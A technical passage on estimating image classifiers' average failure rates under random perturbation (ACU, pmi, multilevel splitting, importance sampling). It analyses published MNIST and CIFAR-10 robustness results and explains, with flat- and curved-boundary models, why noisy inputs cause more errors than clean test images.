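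Zhao and colleagues justify the vote by assuming that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. This is enough with two classes, because the correct label then wins the majority, but not with ten. For example, a classifier that gives the correct label on 15% of a cell and one particular wrong label on 60% beats the 10% expected from random guessing, but the wrong label wins the vote. They concede that the assumption is a strong one if the input space contains "failure regions" where the classifier does very badly, and they propose finding such regions and paying people to label them. Until someone does so, the vote hides errors most completely where the classifier does worst.

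The rule for conflicting labels has the opposite bias. It counts a cell as a complete failure even if a class boundary only crosses a corner and the classifier gets almost all of the cell right. This should seldom matter, because the cells are narrower than $r$, so labels in the data used to estimate $r$ cannot conflict within a cell. Conflicts can arise only with data collected later.

### When the true class changes inside the ball

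r-separation guarantees that no known image of another class lies in the ball. It does not guarantee that every picture in the ball still shows the same thing. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to make an altered version within a fixed L-infinity distance of the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original one.

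| Largest change per pixel | Program | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

None of the unaltered digits changed label in this way. At a radius of 0.3, which Dong and colleagues use for MNIST, at least a fifth of the balls in this experiment therefore contained a picture that most people would call a different digit.

Tramèr and colleagues call a picture of this kind an invariance-based adversarial example if the classifier keeps the old label. An astuteness measure that gives the whole ball the label of its centre counts this mistake as correct. On the successful alterations at 0.3, a normally trained network gave the new human label in 33% of cases, while a network adversarially trained at the same radius never did. Another model had a valid mathematical proof that at least 87% of test images keep the correct label under any change of up to 0.4, but some of the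 labels the proof treats as correct are wrong. The model gave the original label to 96% of the program's 100 altered digits at that distance, but matched the human labels on only 63%. It matched them on 12% of the digits altered by hand.

This is consistent with the measured separation of MNIST. A test digit lies at least 0.812 from every training image of another class, so after a change of 0.3 it is still at least 0.512 from all of them and closer to the original. The data set does not contain images like these altered digits. Tramèr and colleagues point out that MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and that even an infinitely large version of the data set might not include such images.

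A different norm would not solve the problem entirely. One illustration shows two changes to a photograph of a goldfinch, both of the same Euclidean length. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise that a viewer can't see. Constructing a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is provably as hard as building a perfect classifier, because such a distance would let one label any new image correctly from its nearest labelled neighbour.

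The larger CIFAR-10 radius has the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which L-infinity changes of 25/255 (about 0.098) reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. Changes of that size are just inside the ball of radius 0.1 and far outside the customary one. A worst-case figure at radius 0.1 may therefore count some classifiers as wrong for giving the label a person would give.

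The average is much less affected, because changing what a picture shows takes a coordinated change to many pixels, and random noise almost never produces one. Tramèr and colleagues give an example from ImageNet in which a change of 16/255 makes a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, while a random change of the same size doesn't alter what the picture shows. But noise can make an image unreadable. Their framework has a separate category for images that nobody could label. ACU has no such category, so any answer other than the original label counts as an error even when the object is no longer visible. Their volunteers saw clean and deliberately altered digits, not randomly noisy ones, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens. Asking people to label a few hundred random points from the balls would show how often it happens at a given radius.

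## Estimating the misclassified share and averaging it over images

After choosing the balls and their labels, a tester needs to find the share of each ball that the classifier gets wrong. No practical formula gives that share for a neural network, so testers estimate it from random points. Ten thousand points can be enough for an average over a test set, but estimating a very small misclassified share in a single ball can take a hundred million.

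### Plain Monte Carlo

The simplest method, plain Monte Carlo, is to run the classifier on random points of the ball and count errors. After $n$ draws $x'_1, \dots, x'_n$ from the ball $B_i$, the estimate is the fraction of wrong labels:

$$\hat\lambda_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x'_j) \neq y_i \,\big] \qquad\qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_i (1-\lambda_i)}{n}}$$

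The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true share. The standard error is the typical distance between a single estimate and the true share.

Adding noise pushes some pixel values below 0 or above 1. A tester can clip these values or draw noise only from the part of its range that keeps pixels between 0 and 1. The choice matters on MNIST, where most pixels are black. Clipping returns about half of the black pixels to exactly 0, whereas restricting the noise brightens all of them.

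### One draw per image

ACU is a mean over balls, and a mean doesn't require an accurate value for each ball. Suppose the tester draws just one point per image. Since ACU is the expected error after one random perturbation of each image, the share of wrong labels is an unbiased estimate of it. With $m$ randomly chosen images and $n$ draws for each, the squared standard error is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\lambda_i)}{m} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i(1-\lambda_i)]}{m\,n}$$

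The first term comes from the choice of images and the second from the choice of points inside the balls. When $n = 1$, they add up to $\mathrm{ACU}(1-\mathrm{ACU})/m$, however unevenly the errors are spread across images. For 10,000 images and an ACU of 0.3, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.21/10{,}000}$, or about 0.005. This precision takes 10,000 runs of the classifier, as many as measuring test error on the same images.

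Extra draws per image shrink only the second term. If the classifier gets every ball either wholly right or wholly wrong, that term is already zero, so extra draws don't help. If it misclassifies 30% of every ball, the first term is zero, and taking 100 draws per image instead of one cuts the standard error by a factor of ten. For a fixed number of classifier runs, using more images is never worse than taking more draws per image, but the size of the test set limits how many images are available.

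A comparison with test error needs more care, because the difference may be much smaller than either figure. The tester should compute it image by image, so that images with the same result before and after the noise cancel out. With one draw per image, the standard error of $\mathrm{ACU} - e$ is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-e)\,a + e\,b}{m}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the loss and recovery rates. One of the invented examples above had a test error of 16.28%, a loss rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 6%, which puts ACU 0.14 percentage points below test error. On 10,000 images the standard error of that difference is 0.13 points, so a single draw per image can't settle whether ACU is above or below test error. Treating the two figures as independent would make matters worse, with a standard error of 0.52 points. Taking 100 draws per image reduces it to about 0.013 points or less for those particular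 10,000 images, although it doesn't remove the uncertainty about other images.

### Small shares in a single ball

For one ball, the useful measure of precision is the standard error relative to the share, which is about $1/\sqrt{n\lambda_i}$ when $\lambda_i$ is small. A relative standard error of 10% requires $n\lambda_i = 100$, so the tester needs enough draws to get about 100 misclassified ones. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule, that estimating a probability near $10^{-r}$ with an error of 10% takes $10^{r+2}$ samples. A share of one in a million therefore takes 100 million draws.

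When a tester sees no errors, the usual formula gives a share of zero with a standard error of zero if it estimates the variance from the draws. This standard error is misleading, because after $n$ draws without an error, the 95% upper limit on the share is still about $3/n$. For a thousand draws, the limit is about 0.3%, so the test can't rule out smaller nonzero shares.

None of this matters much for ACU. A ball with a share of one in a million adds practically nothing to an average of 2%, so the tester can record it as zero. Small shares matter to someone who has to show that failures around one particular input are extremely rare, or who wants to know which of two very stable models is more stable.

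### Adaptive multilevel splitting

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applies adaptive multilevel splitting, an existing statistical method for rare events, to neural networks. The method replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones.

The method needs a score that shows how close a point is to being misclassified, because a plain record of right and wrong gives no hint of where to look. Let $z_j(x')$ be the number that the network computes for label $j$ just before it picks the largest. The score is

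$$s(x') = \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x') - z_y(x')$$

which is negative where the classifier is right and rises to zero at the edge of a misclassified region. Webb and colleagues take $y$ to be the label the network gives to the unperturbed image. To measure unastuteness, $y$ must be the true label.

Next comes a series of rising levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$. A point can only reach level 0 by also being above all the lower levels, so the misclassified share is a product of conditional probabilities:

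$$\lambda = \Pr(s \ge L_1) \times \Pr(s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1) \times \dots \times \Pr(s \ge 0 \mid s \ge L_{K-1})$$

The procedure chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw $N$ random points from the ball and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that the best tenth of the points reach, or at 0 if that score is above 0. Record the fraction of points at or above the level, which is a tenth unless the level is 0.
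3. Discard the points below the level and refill the set to $N$ by copying survivors at random.
4. Move each copy $M$ times. Each time, propose a small random step and take it only if the new point is still inside the ball and still at or above the level.
5. Go back to step 2 with the moved points. Once the level has reached 0, multiply all the recorded fractions.

If five rounds each keep a tenth of the points and 30% of the points in the sixth are misclassified, the estimate is $0.1^5 \times 0.3$, or three in a million. Without the moves in step 4, the set would soon consist of copies of a few early points and would represent only their immediate surroundings.

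In a ball with no misclassified points, the levels would keep approaching zero and the procedure would never end. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running product falls below a chosen minimum, and return zero. In one of their MNIST experiments, the minimum was $e^{-250}$, about $10^{-109}$. A positive result proves that the ball contains a misclassified point, because the procedure has found one, but a result of zero does not prove that there are none.

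The first test of splitting used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier work had established that, of 500 statements about this network, 172 had counterexamples and 328 had none. Splitting sorted all 500 correctly. Plain Monte Carlo, with ten billion draws per statement, found no counterexamples for eight of the 172. Where plain Monte Carlo could give a reliable estimate, the two methods agreed closely.

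### Costs and failures of splitting

Webb and colleagues used 10,000 points and 1,000 moves per round on the collision network, or about ten million classifier runs per level. A share of one in a million takes six levels, so about 60 million runs, compared with 100 million for plain Monte Carlo at 10% precision. Plain Monte Carlo needs a fifth as many runs as splitting at a share of one in a hundred thousand, but about a thousand times as many at one in a billion. The two methods need the same number of runs at a share of about two in a million, or about two in a hundred thousand with only 100 moves per round.

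The paper's own comparison favors splitting more, with about three seconds for splitting and three minutes for plain sampling. But the plain method used ten billion draws even where violations were common. For a share of 10%, it needs only 900 draws to reach a relative standard error of 10%.

The method is slow on larger networks. On a network with about two million parameters, trained on the CIFAR-100 photographs, one ball took five to fifteen minutes. At ten minutes each, 10,000 test images would take 69 days on the same hardware. Dong and colleagues, who use the method for their image models, report 0.43 seconds per MNIST ball, or a little over eight hours for their 70,000 balls. To estimate only the mean, they could have taken one plain draw from each ball, with a standard error below 0.2 percentage points.

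Splitting adds information about extremely stable balls. Around one MNIST digit, Dong and colleagues found a misclassified share of $5.85 \times 10^{-19}$ for their normally trained model. Plain sampling would need about $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ draws to confirm that, which would take nearly 100,000 years even at the speed of the small collision network. This ball fails the worst-case test, but its misclassified share is too small to visibly change ACU.

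Webb and colleagues also used such small shares to follow a network during training. They took an MNIST network that had been trained in the ordinary way and trained it further with a method that guards against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Its stability improved at a radius of 0.2, but at 0.3 it began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data. They then compared their estimates with the mathematical guarantees that the same training method provides for individual images. The share of images with a guarantee is a lower limit on the share that are truly stable, and the share for which splitting returns zero is an upper limit if the sampling works. They could not compute the guarantees at 0.2 and 0.3 because the computation ran out of memory.

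Splitting gives an unbiased estimate only if the moves spread the points perfectly over each region and the scores vary continuously. In practice, the moves only approximately achieve this spread. Webb and colleagues found more bias for rarer events and when they kept a quarter or a half of the points in each round instead of a tenth. They needed up to 2,000 moves per round to get similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, whose images have about four times as many input values as MNIST's. Errors also multiply across rounds. Estimating a share near $10^{-19}$ takes about 19 rounds when a tenth of the points are kept each time, and overestimating the fraction by 10% in every round makes the final estimate about six times the true value.

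A more troublesome failure can occur when a ball contains two separate misclassified regions, both far too small for the first 10,000 draws to hit. Suppose scores rise gradually towards the first region, while the second is larger but surrounded by low scores. Within a few rounds nearly all the surviving points will have gathered near the first region, and the estimate will leave out the second. Repeated runs may all miss it, so close agreement between them doesn't show that the estimate is correct. Webb and colleagues used a better check. They enlarged the radius until errors were common enough for plain Monte Carlo to estimate, then compared the results of the two methods.

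### Newer estimators

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues still recommended Webb and colleagues' estimator for models with very high robustness, but added that later white-box estimators, which use information from inside the network such as its gradients, are more efficient. The splitting method described above uses only the network's outputs. Webb and colleagues had suggested gradient-based moves as the obvious improvement.

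Much recent work on rare failures in reliability engineering uses importance sampling instead. The tester draws from a distribution $q$ that favours failures, then corrects for this by weighting each failure by $p(x')/q(x')$, where $p$ is the original density. The ideal $q$ produces only failures, in proportion to $p$. Each weight then equals the failure probability exactly, but constructing this $q$ requires knowing that probability in advance. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) points out that the ideal distribution can be so concentrated that it is hard to sample, particularly in high dimensions, and uses a relaxed version. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) and related work build $q$ from normalizing flows, which are neural networks that turn simple random noise into draws from a complicated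 distribution.

These methods can miss failure regions too. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example in which an existing method misses one of three failure regions and produces a biased estimate. A distribution with heavier tails does better because it reaches further out. Success on two-dimensional examples is therefore weak evidence that a method will work in a ball with 3,072 dimensions. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling for neural networks because it works poorly in many dimensions.

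### Weighting by operational profile

ACU gives every ball the same weight. A safety engineer may instead want the failure rate in service, where some inputs are far more common than others. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a system will meet in use, and the probability of misclassification per input (pmi) is the chance that the classifier mislabels the next one. If $m$ non-overlapping cells cover the whole input space and $w_i$ is the probability that an input falls in cell $i$, then

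$$\mathrm{pmi} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \lambda_i$$

With equal weights $w_i = 1/m$, the formula gives ACU.

Both Liverpool studies, by Zhao and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues, estimate the weights by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each data point and adds up the bumps. The total is high where data are plentiful. In the unit-square examples, a cell's weight is the height of this surface at the cell's centre times the cell's area. Plain Monte Carlo gives the misclassified shares.

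| Data set | Test error | Number of cells | ACU | pmi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 62,500 | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 62,500 | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 250,000 | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, pmi divided by ACU is 1.64, so inputs are on average 1.64 times as dense in the misclassified area as over the whole square. The crowded class boundary described above causes this difference. In the sparse set, the profile is flatter and pmi and ACU are nearly equal.

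The difference between pmi and test error is harder to accept. Zhao and colleagues note that ordinary accuracy testing already estimates the pmi, provided the test set represents the inputs the classifier receives in use. Both studies assume that their data are representative in this way. The two columns then estimate the same quantity, yet test error is 3.7 times the pmi in the main example and almost ten times in the sparse one. Robustness can't explain the gap, because cells that cover the whole space leave nothing outside the test distribution to be robust against.

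Two features of the method probably lower the pmi. The first is the rule that counts the classifier's output as a vote on the correct label of an empty cell, which hides errors. The gap is widest for the sparse data, where more cells should be empty, and narrowest for the dense data. The second is the width of the bumps, which is 0.2, or 50 cells, in the main example, so the estimated profile flattens any narrow peak in the density of inputs near the class boundary.

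The published confidence limits don't help here. For the main example, the upper 97.5% limit on the pmi is 0.4899%, against an estimate of 0.4891%. (The column headed "variance" in both papers must contain standard deviations, because the limits follow from the other figures only if it does.) This precision depends on assuming that the errors in all the weights and shares are independent, so that they largely cancel over 62,500 cells. But neighbouring cells take their weights from almost the same data points, so their errors are far from independent. If all the errors were in the same direction, the standard deviation could be up to 250 times larger (the square root of the number of cells), or about 0.1 percentage points. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to justify but assume it for mathematical convenience. The calculation also leaves out errors from the voting rule.

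Dong and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume a uniform distribution within each small cell, where inputs differ only by noise. They accept that natural variation such as lighting may follow another distribution, and that a safety case would have to justify the chosen distribution.

### Weights for image balls

For images, Dong and colleagues estimate the density in the latent space of the autoencoder. Each image in the data set supplies one ball, and the density at its latent position becomes the ball's weight. They pick $k$ balls at random, estimate each share $\lambda_i$ by splitting, and compute

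$$\widehat{\mathrm{pmi}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i w_i} \qquad\qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{k-1}\left( \frac{\sum_i w_i \lambda_i^2}{\sum_i w_i} - \widehat{\mathrm{pmi}}^{\,2} \right)$$

The variance formula accounts only for the choice of balls, assuming that errors in the individual shares and weights are negligible. It also divides by $k-1$ however uneven the weights are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 balls have a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of 1. The weighted mean is then about as precise as a plain mean over 12 balls, since $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2 \approx 12$. If the weights are unrelated to the shares, the formula understates the standard error by a factor of about nine.

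A more basic problem is that weighting the balls by density counts the operational profile twice when they come from a data set that already represents it. Common kinds of image contribute more balls to begin with. The weights are needed on a grid, where empty areas have as many cells as crowded areas of the same size and only the weights account for density.

Suppose that, of 100 images, 90 are of a common kind that the classifier always gets right and 10 are of a rare kind with a misclassified share of 20%. The failure rate in use and the plain average are both 2%. If the two kinds occupy equal volumes of latent space, the common images have nine times the density. The density-weighted mean is then $(10 \times 0.2)/(90 \times 9 + 10)$, or 0.24%, about an eighth of the true rate. Under Dong and colleagues' assumption about their data, equal weights would have been correct. If the centres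 come from another distribution, the correct weight for each is its operational density divided by its density under that distribution.

Weighting has a large effect on MNIST. The normally trained model has a test error of 2.35%. Its ACU, which Dong and colleagues plot without giving a number, settles above that, while its pmi is 0.000474, or 0.047%, about one-fiftieth of the test error. Both measures use the same model and the same balls and differ only in their weights. On CIFAR-10, where the estimated profile is flatter, ACU and pmi are much closer.

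Dong and colleagues attribute the MNIST gap to a very uneven profile, and they note that the variance oscillates and the upper limit is loose. This describes the arithmetic fairly, but it doesn't make the pmi of 0.047% a credible failure rate. The model's error on unperturbed images is 0.77%, or 16 times the pmi, even when the test images are pooled with the 60,000 training images, on which its error is only 0.51%. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel is unlikely to remove fifteen in sixteen of those errors. Double counting and the autoencoder's simplified copies are more likely explanations for the low pmi.

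In the earlier study, Zhao and colleagues used only the most probable latent cells and reported an ACU of 10.66% and a pmi of 3.65% for an MNIST network with the same training and test errors. That pmi is 77 times the later one and is above test error, while the later one is below it. A low pmi therefore can't replace ACU in a comparison with test error.

### What to state with the figure

A reader can compare an average failure rate with test error only if the tester states:

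- whether the figure is ACU, pmi or a worst-case rate, with the test error and the error at the centres beside it;
- the norm, the radius, the distribution of the noise and the treatment of pixel values outside the permitted range;
- which images supply the centres, how many there are, and how the tester assigned labels;
- the number of draws per ball or, for splitting, the number of points, the fraction kept, the number of moves and the minimum below which a share counts as zero;
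- the weights and the data behind them, with the unweighted mean and the effective number of balls, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, if the weights are unequal;
- the standard error of the difference from test error, computed image by image where both figures use the same images;
- the spread of the misclassified shares, if there were enough draws per ball to measure it.

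## Why normally trained models fail more often in the balls than on the test set

The two Liverpool studies contain three comparisons in which a normally trained image model's average failure rate is between 2.8 and 4.5 times its test error:

| Study | Data set | Test error | Average failure rate | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2021 | MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | ACU |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | ACU |
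| Dong and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 31.52% | pmi |

The last row gives the pmi because Dong and colleagues only plot the ACU of this model. On CIFAR-10 the two measures are close, and in the 2021 study they differ by 0.4 percentage points. The ACU of the normally trained MNIST model from 2022 is also above its test error.

The MNIST model in the 2022 study is a small network with one hidden layer of 256 units, and the CIFAR-10 model has about 15 million parameters. The CIFAR-10 figure of 31.52% comes from 25,000 balls of radius 0.1. With roughly equal weights, the choice of balls adds a standard error of at most 0.3 points, so the 23-point gap can't be due to chance.

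If the model's error rate is the same on the centres as on the test images, then by the loss and recovery identity the loss rate is between 25% and 34%, whatever the recovery rate. This means that a random point in the ball around a correctly classified centre gets the wrong label at least a quarter of the time. But the centres are decoded images, and the results tables don't give the error on them. If the model mislabelled a fifth of the centres and recovered nothing around them, a loss rate of 14% would be enough to account for the error in the balls.

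### A flat boundary close to the image

Random noise causes errors when an image lies very close to a boundary between two labels. Suppose that the boundary is flat and lies at a Euclidean distance $\delta$ from a correctly classified image. Let $w$ be the vector of length 1 that points straight at the boundary, and let $u$ be the noise, with each $u_i$ drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The noise moves the image towards the boundary by

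$$w \cdot u = \sum_i w_i u_i$$

and the label changes if this exceeds $\delta$. Each $u_i$ has a mean of zero and a variance of $\varepsilon^2/3$. Since the squares of the $w_i$ add up to 1, the sum also has a variance of $\varepsilon^2/3$, however many pixels there are. If no few pixels dominate $w$, the sum nearly follows a normal distribution, so the misclassified share is

$$\lambda \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{3}\,\delta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

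where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. This ignores the clipping of pixel values.

| Distance to the boundary | Misclassified share at radius 0.1 | Misclassified share at radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 36% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 0.3% |
| 0.10 | 4% | 2 in 100 million |
| 0.25 | under 0.001% | practically zero |

The share falls steeply with distance from the boundary because the standard deviation of the movement is only 0.058 at radius 0.1. An image 0.05 from the boundary is less than one standard deviation away, while an image 0.25 from it is more than four away. The average over a test set therefore depends almost entirely on how many images lie within about 0.15 of a boundary.

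An attacker limited to the same radius can move the image towards the boundary by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which is $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of $w$. On CIFAR-10 this can reach the $55\varepsilon$ mentioned earlier. At radius 0.1 that is about 5.5, or 96 times the standard deviation of the random movement.

### Why losses outweigh recoveries

Noise can also move a misclassified image back across the boundary. If only two labels are involved, noise corrects a misclassified image at distance 0.05 from the boundary 19% of the time, as often as it causes a correctly classified image at the same distance to be misclassified. The average error rises because there are usually more correctly classified images near the boundary than misclassified ones.

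Suppose 100 images lie at distance 0.05, with 80 on the correct side and 20 on the wrong side. Noise turns about 15.5 of the 80 into errors and corrects about 3.9 of the 20, so the error rate among these images rises from 20% to about 32%. If 50 images were on each side, the new errors and the corrections would cancel, and the error rate would stay at 50%.

### Tests of the flat-boundary account

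Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the same relation in reverse with Gaussian noise. If a boundary is flat and a share $\mu$ of noisy copies gets the wrong label, the nearest error lies at a distance of $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, this distance is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the original, 24 times as far.

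For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to look for the nearest error within a distance of 1. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, including normally trained ones. Most results were close to the values expected for a flat decision boundary. PGD gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, so the agreement is between noise errors and the errors that PGD could find.

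Individual images fit the formula less well. For one CIFAR-10 image, the formula predicted the nearest "frog" error at 0.081, but the attack found one at 0.159. (Ford and colleagues state an error rate of 0.21% for this image, which would give 0.11. A distance of 0.081 corresponds to 2.1%, so one of the numbers is probably a slip.) For an ImageNet panda, the formula predicted a "miniature poodle" error at 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label found an "indri" error at only 0.024. Fitting a flat boundary to one wrong label can therefore miss a much closer region with another.

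A related result holds for boundaries of any shape. If at least 1% of an image's Gaussian-noisy copies are misclassified, at least half of all its noisy copies lie within $2.33\sigma$ of an error. Ford and colleagues derive this from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, under which a flat boundary keeps noisy copies as far from errors as possible for a given error rate. At $\sigma = 0.058$, which matches uniform noise of radius 0.1, this distance is 0.13, so worst-case failures are close to at least half of the noisy copies, though not necessarily to the original image.

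Training on noise does not easily remove these errors. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.15$, it misclassified only 0.1% of noisy training images but 22.5% of noisy test images. Their normally trained network misclassified 5% of clean test images.

### Experiments in which random noise seems harmless

Other work appears to suggest the opposite. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that for a flat boundary, a change in a random direction must typically be about $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the smallest change that alters the label, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. They call this a "blessing of dimensionality", because an image very close to a boundary can still keep its label under random noise. In an intermediate case, where an attacker may choose any change within a random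 subspace of $m$ dimensions, the required length is about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times the smallest.

They checked this on four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. With $m$ between 1% and 100% of $n$, the average length was within 10% of the prediction. They did not test a single random direction in these checks, since even 1% of $n$ gives an attacker about 31 dimensions to search on CIFAR-10. Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extended the theory to uniform noise in several norms, including the L-infinity noise used for ACU, in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*. They report that their bounds accurately predict the robustness of deep image classifiers.

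In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that random noise usually didn't change the label, even when the noise was much larger than a successful attack. They trained a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. For each correctly classified image, they followed the gradient of the loss until the label changed and recorded the distance. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from Euclidean balls with radii of 1, 2, 5 and 10 times that distance, and counted the image as vulnerable if any of them changed the label.

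On the test images, the median share of vulnerable images was 0.17% at twice the attack distance, 2.57% at five times and 40.57% at ten times. For two standard ImageNet networks, the shares at ten times the attack distance were 2.5% and 1.4%. A vulnerable image may have had only one failure in 2,000 draws, so the average failure rate over the same draws could be up to 2,000 times smaller than these shares.

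Most of the disagreement disappears once the noise is measured against the distance to the boundary. For a flat boundary and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the misclassified shares are:

| Noise length divided by distance to the boundary | Misclassified share | Where this ratio occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | practically zero | Sutton and colleagues, third noise level |
| 10 | 1.5 in 100 million | Sutton and colleagues, highest noise level |
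| 24 | 1% | Ford and colleagues, 1% error rate |
| 55 | 16% | Fawzi and colleagues, $\sqrt{n}$ rule |
| 64 | 19% | Radius 0.1, boundary at 0.05 |

Sutton and colleagues stopped at ten times the attack distance, where a flat boundary would produce almost no failures. If the boundary is 0.05 from an image, noise of radius 0.1 is 64 times as long as that distance.

The choice of norm matters for the same reason. Sutton and colleagues prove that if noise comes from a Euclidean ball of radius $R$, the misclassified share is at most

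$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\delta^2}{R^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows and $R$ stays fixed. They warn that L-infinity noise behaves differently, because its Euclidean length grows with $\sqrt{n}$ at a fixed radius. Setting $R = \varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}$ makes the limit approach $\frac{1}{2}\exp(-3\delta^2/2\varepsilon^2)$, which no longer depends on $n$. With a boundary at 0.05 and a radius of 0.1, this is 34%, consistent with the estimate of 19%. More pixels therefore make random noise harmless only if the total length of the noise doesn't grow with them.

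But noise length doesn't explain all of the failures. At ten times the attack distance, about 3 images in 100,000 would fail at least once in 2,000 draws if the boundary were flat, but about 40% did. This is most likely because the attack overestimates the distance, since it follows the gradient in a straight line and may miss a closer part of the boundary. If the true distance were 61% of the recorded one, half of the images would fail at least once. Curved boundaries could also cause extra failures.

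### Curved boundaries and several wrong labels

The distance to the nearest error determines the misclassified share only if the boundary is nearly flat over the whole length of the noise. Suppose a classifier is correct within a Euclidean distance of 3 from an image and wrong everywhere beyond it. Noise of length 3.2 then always causes an error, whereas it would practically never cause one if the boundary were flat at distance 3. Conversely, a tiny misclassified region right beside the image would leave the share near zero.

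Even slight curvature in the boundary can substantially change the misclassified share. For a boundary shaped like a sphere of radius $\rho$, noise of length $\ell$ changes the effective distance by about $\ell^2/2\rho$. With $\ell = 3.2$ and $\rho = 100$, the change is 0.05. For an image at distance 0.05, a boundary that curves around the image reduces the effective distance to zero and raises the misclassified share from 19% to about 50%. If the boundary curves away, the effective distance is 0.10 and the share falls to 4%. This curvature would have little effect on an attack that moves the image by only 0.05.

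The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues applies only if the decision boundary isn't too curved. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10, the boundary's radius of curvature must be more than 15,000 times its distance from the image. Their plots of two-dimensional slices show nearly flat boundaries except at junctions, where boundaries with different classes meet. The theorem allows for these junctions because it limits the curvature of the boundary between each pair of classes, not of the combined boundary. But the slices don't show the curvature in all directions, and Fawzi and colleagues found that the condition held only for random subspaces with about a thousandth of the input's dimensions, not for a single direction.

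An image can also be near several boundaries at once. With one flat boundary at distance 0.10, about 4% of the ball of radius 0.1 is misclassified. Nine such boundaries, one for each wrong CIFAR-10 label, could raise this to as much as 37% if the regions behind them hardly overlap. A ten-class model can therefore have a high average failure rate even if no single boundary is extremely close.

### How much of the CIFAR-10 gap this explains

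Running the flat-boundary calculation in reverse gives the distances from the boundary that would produce the 2022 result for CIFAR-10. Suppose each image has one flat boundary, misclassified images have negative distances, and the distances are normally distributed. A test error of 8.54% and an average failure rate of 31.52% at radius 0.1 then require a mean distance of 0.030 and a standard deviation of 0.022.

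Such distances would make the model extremely fragile. A change of length 0.030, spread evenly over an image, alters each value by about a seventh of one brightness step. Sutton and colleagues report mean attack distances for test images ranging from 0.35 for cats against dogs to 1.47 for cars against horses. Their networks only had to separate two classes, and their attack overestimates distances, but even the smallest of these means is more than ten times 0.030.

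Dong and colleagues also checked this with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters a label. Its mean perturbation on 60,000 CIFAR-10 images was 0.0318, almost the same as the mean absolute distance of 0.031 that the normal distribution implies. However, the comparison doesn't state the norm, and the match holds only if it is Euclidean.

The MNIST results cast doubt on reading DeepFool's perturbation sizes as Euclidean distances. For the digit with a misclassified share of $5.85 \times 10^{-19}$, DeepFool found a perturbation of size 0.3151. A flat boundary at that Euclidean distance would give a share of about 3% at radius 0.3. If 0.3151 is an L-infinity size instead, the Euclidean distance can be up to 28 times as large, which would easily explain the tiny share. On CIFAR-10, however, an L-infinity reading usually puts the boundary too far away for random noise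 to reach. For example, a perturbation of 0.0318 per pixel with a Euclidean length ten times as large would give a share of about 2 in 100 million.

One CIFAR-10 image is hard to explain with a flat boundary, whether its DeepFool perturbation of 0.0189 is measured in the Euclidean or the L-infinity norm. Its misclassified share is 41.77%, but a flat boundary at a Euclidean distance of 0.0189 gives only 37%. If 0.0189 is the L-infinity size, the Euclidean distance is at least as large, so the share would be at most 37%. Either DeepFool missed a closer error, or the model's errors surround the image more than a single flat boundary allows.

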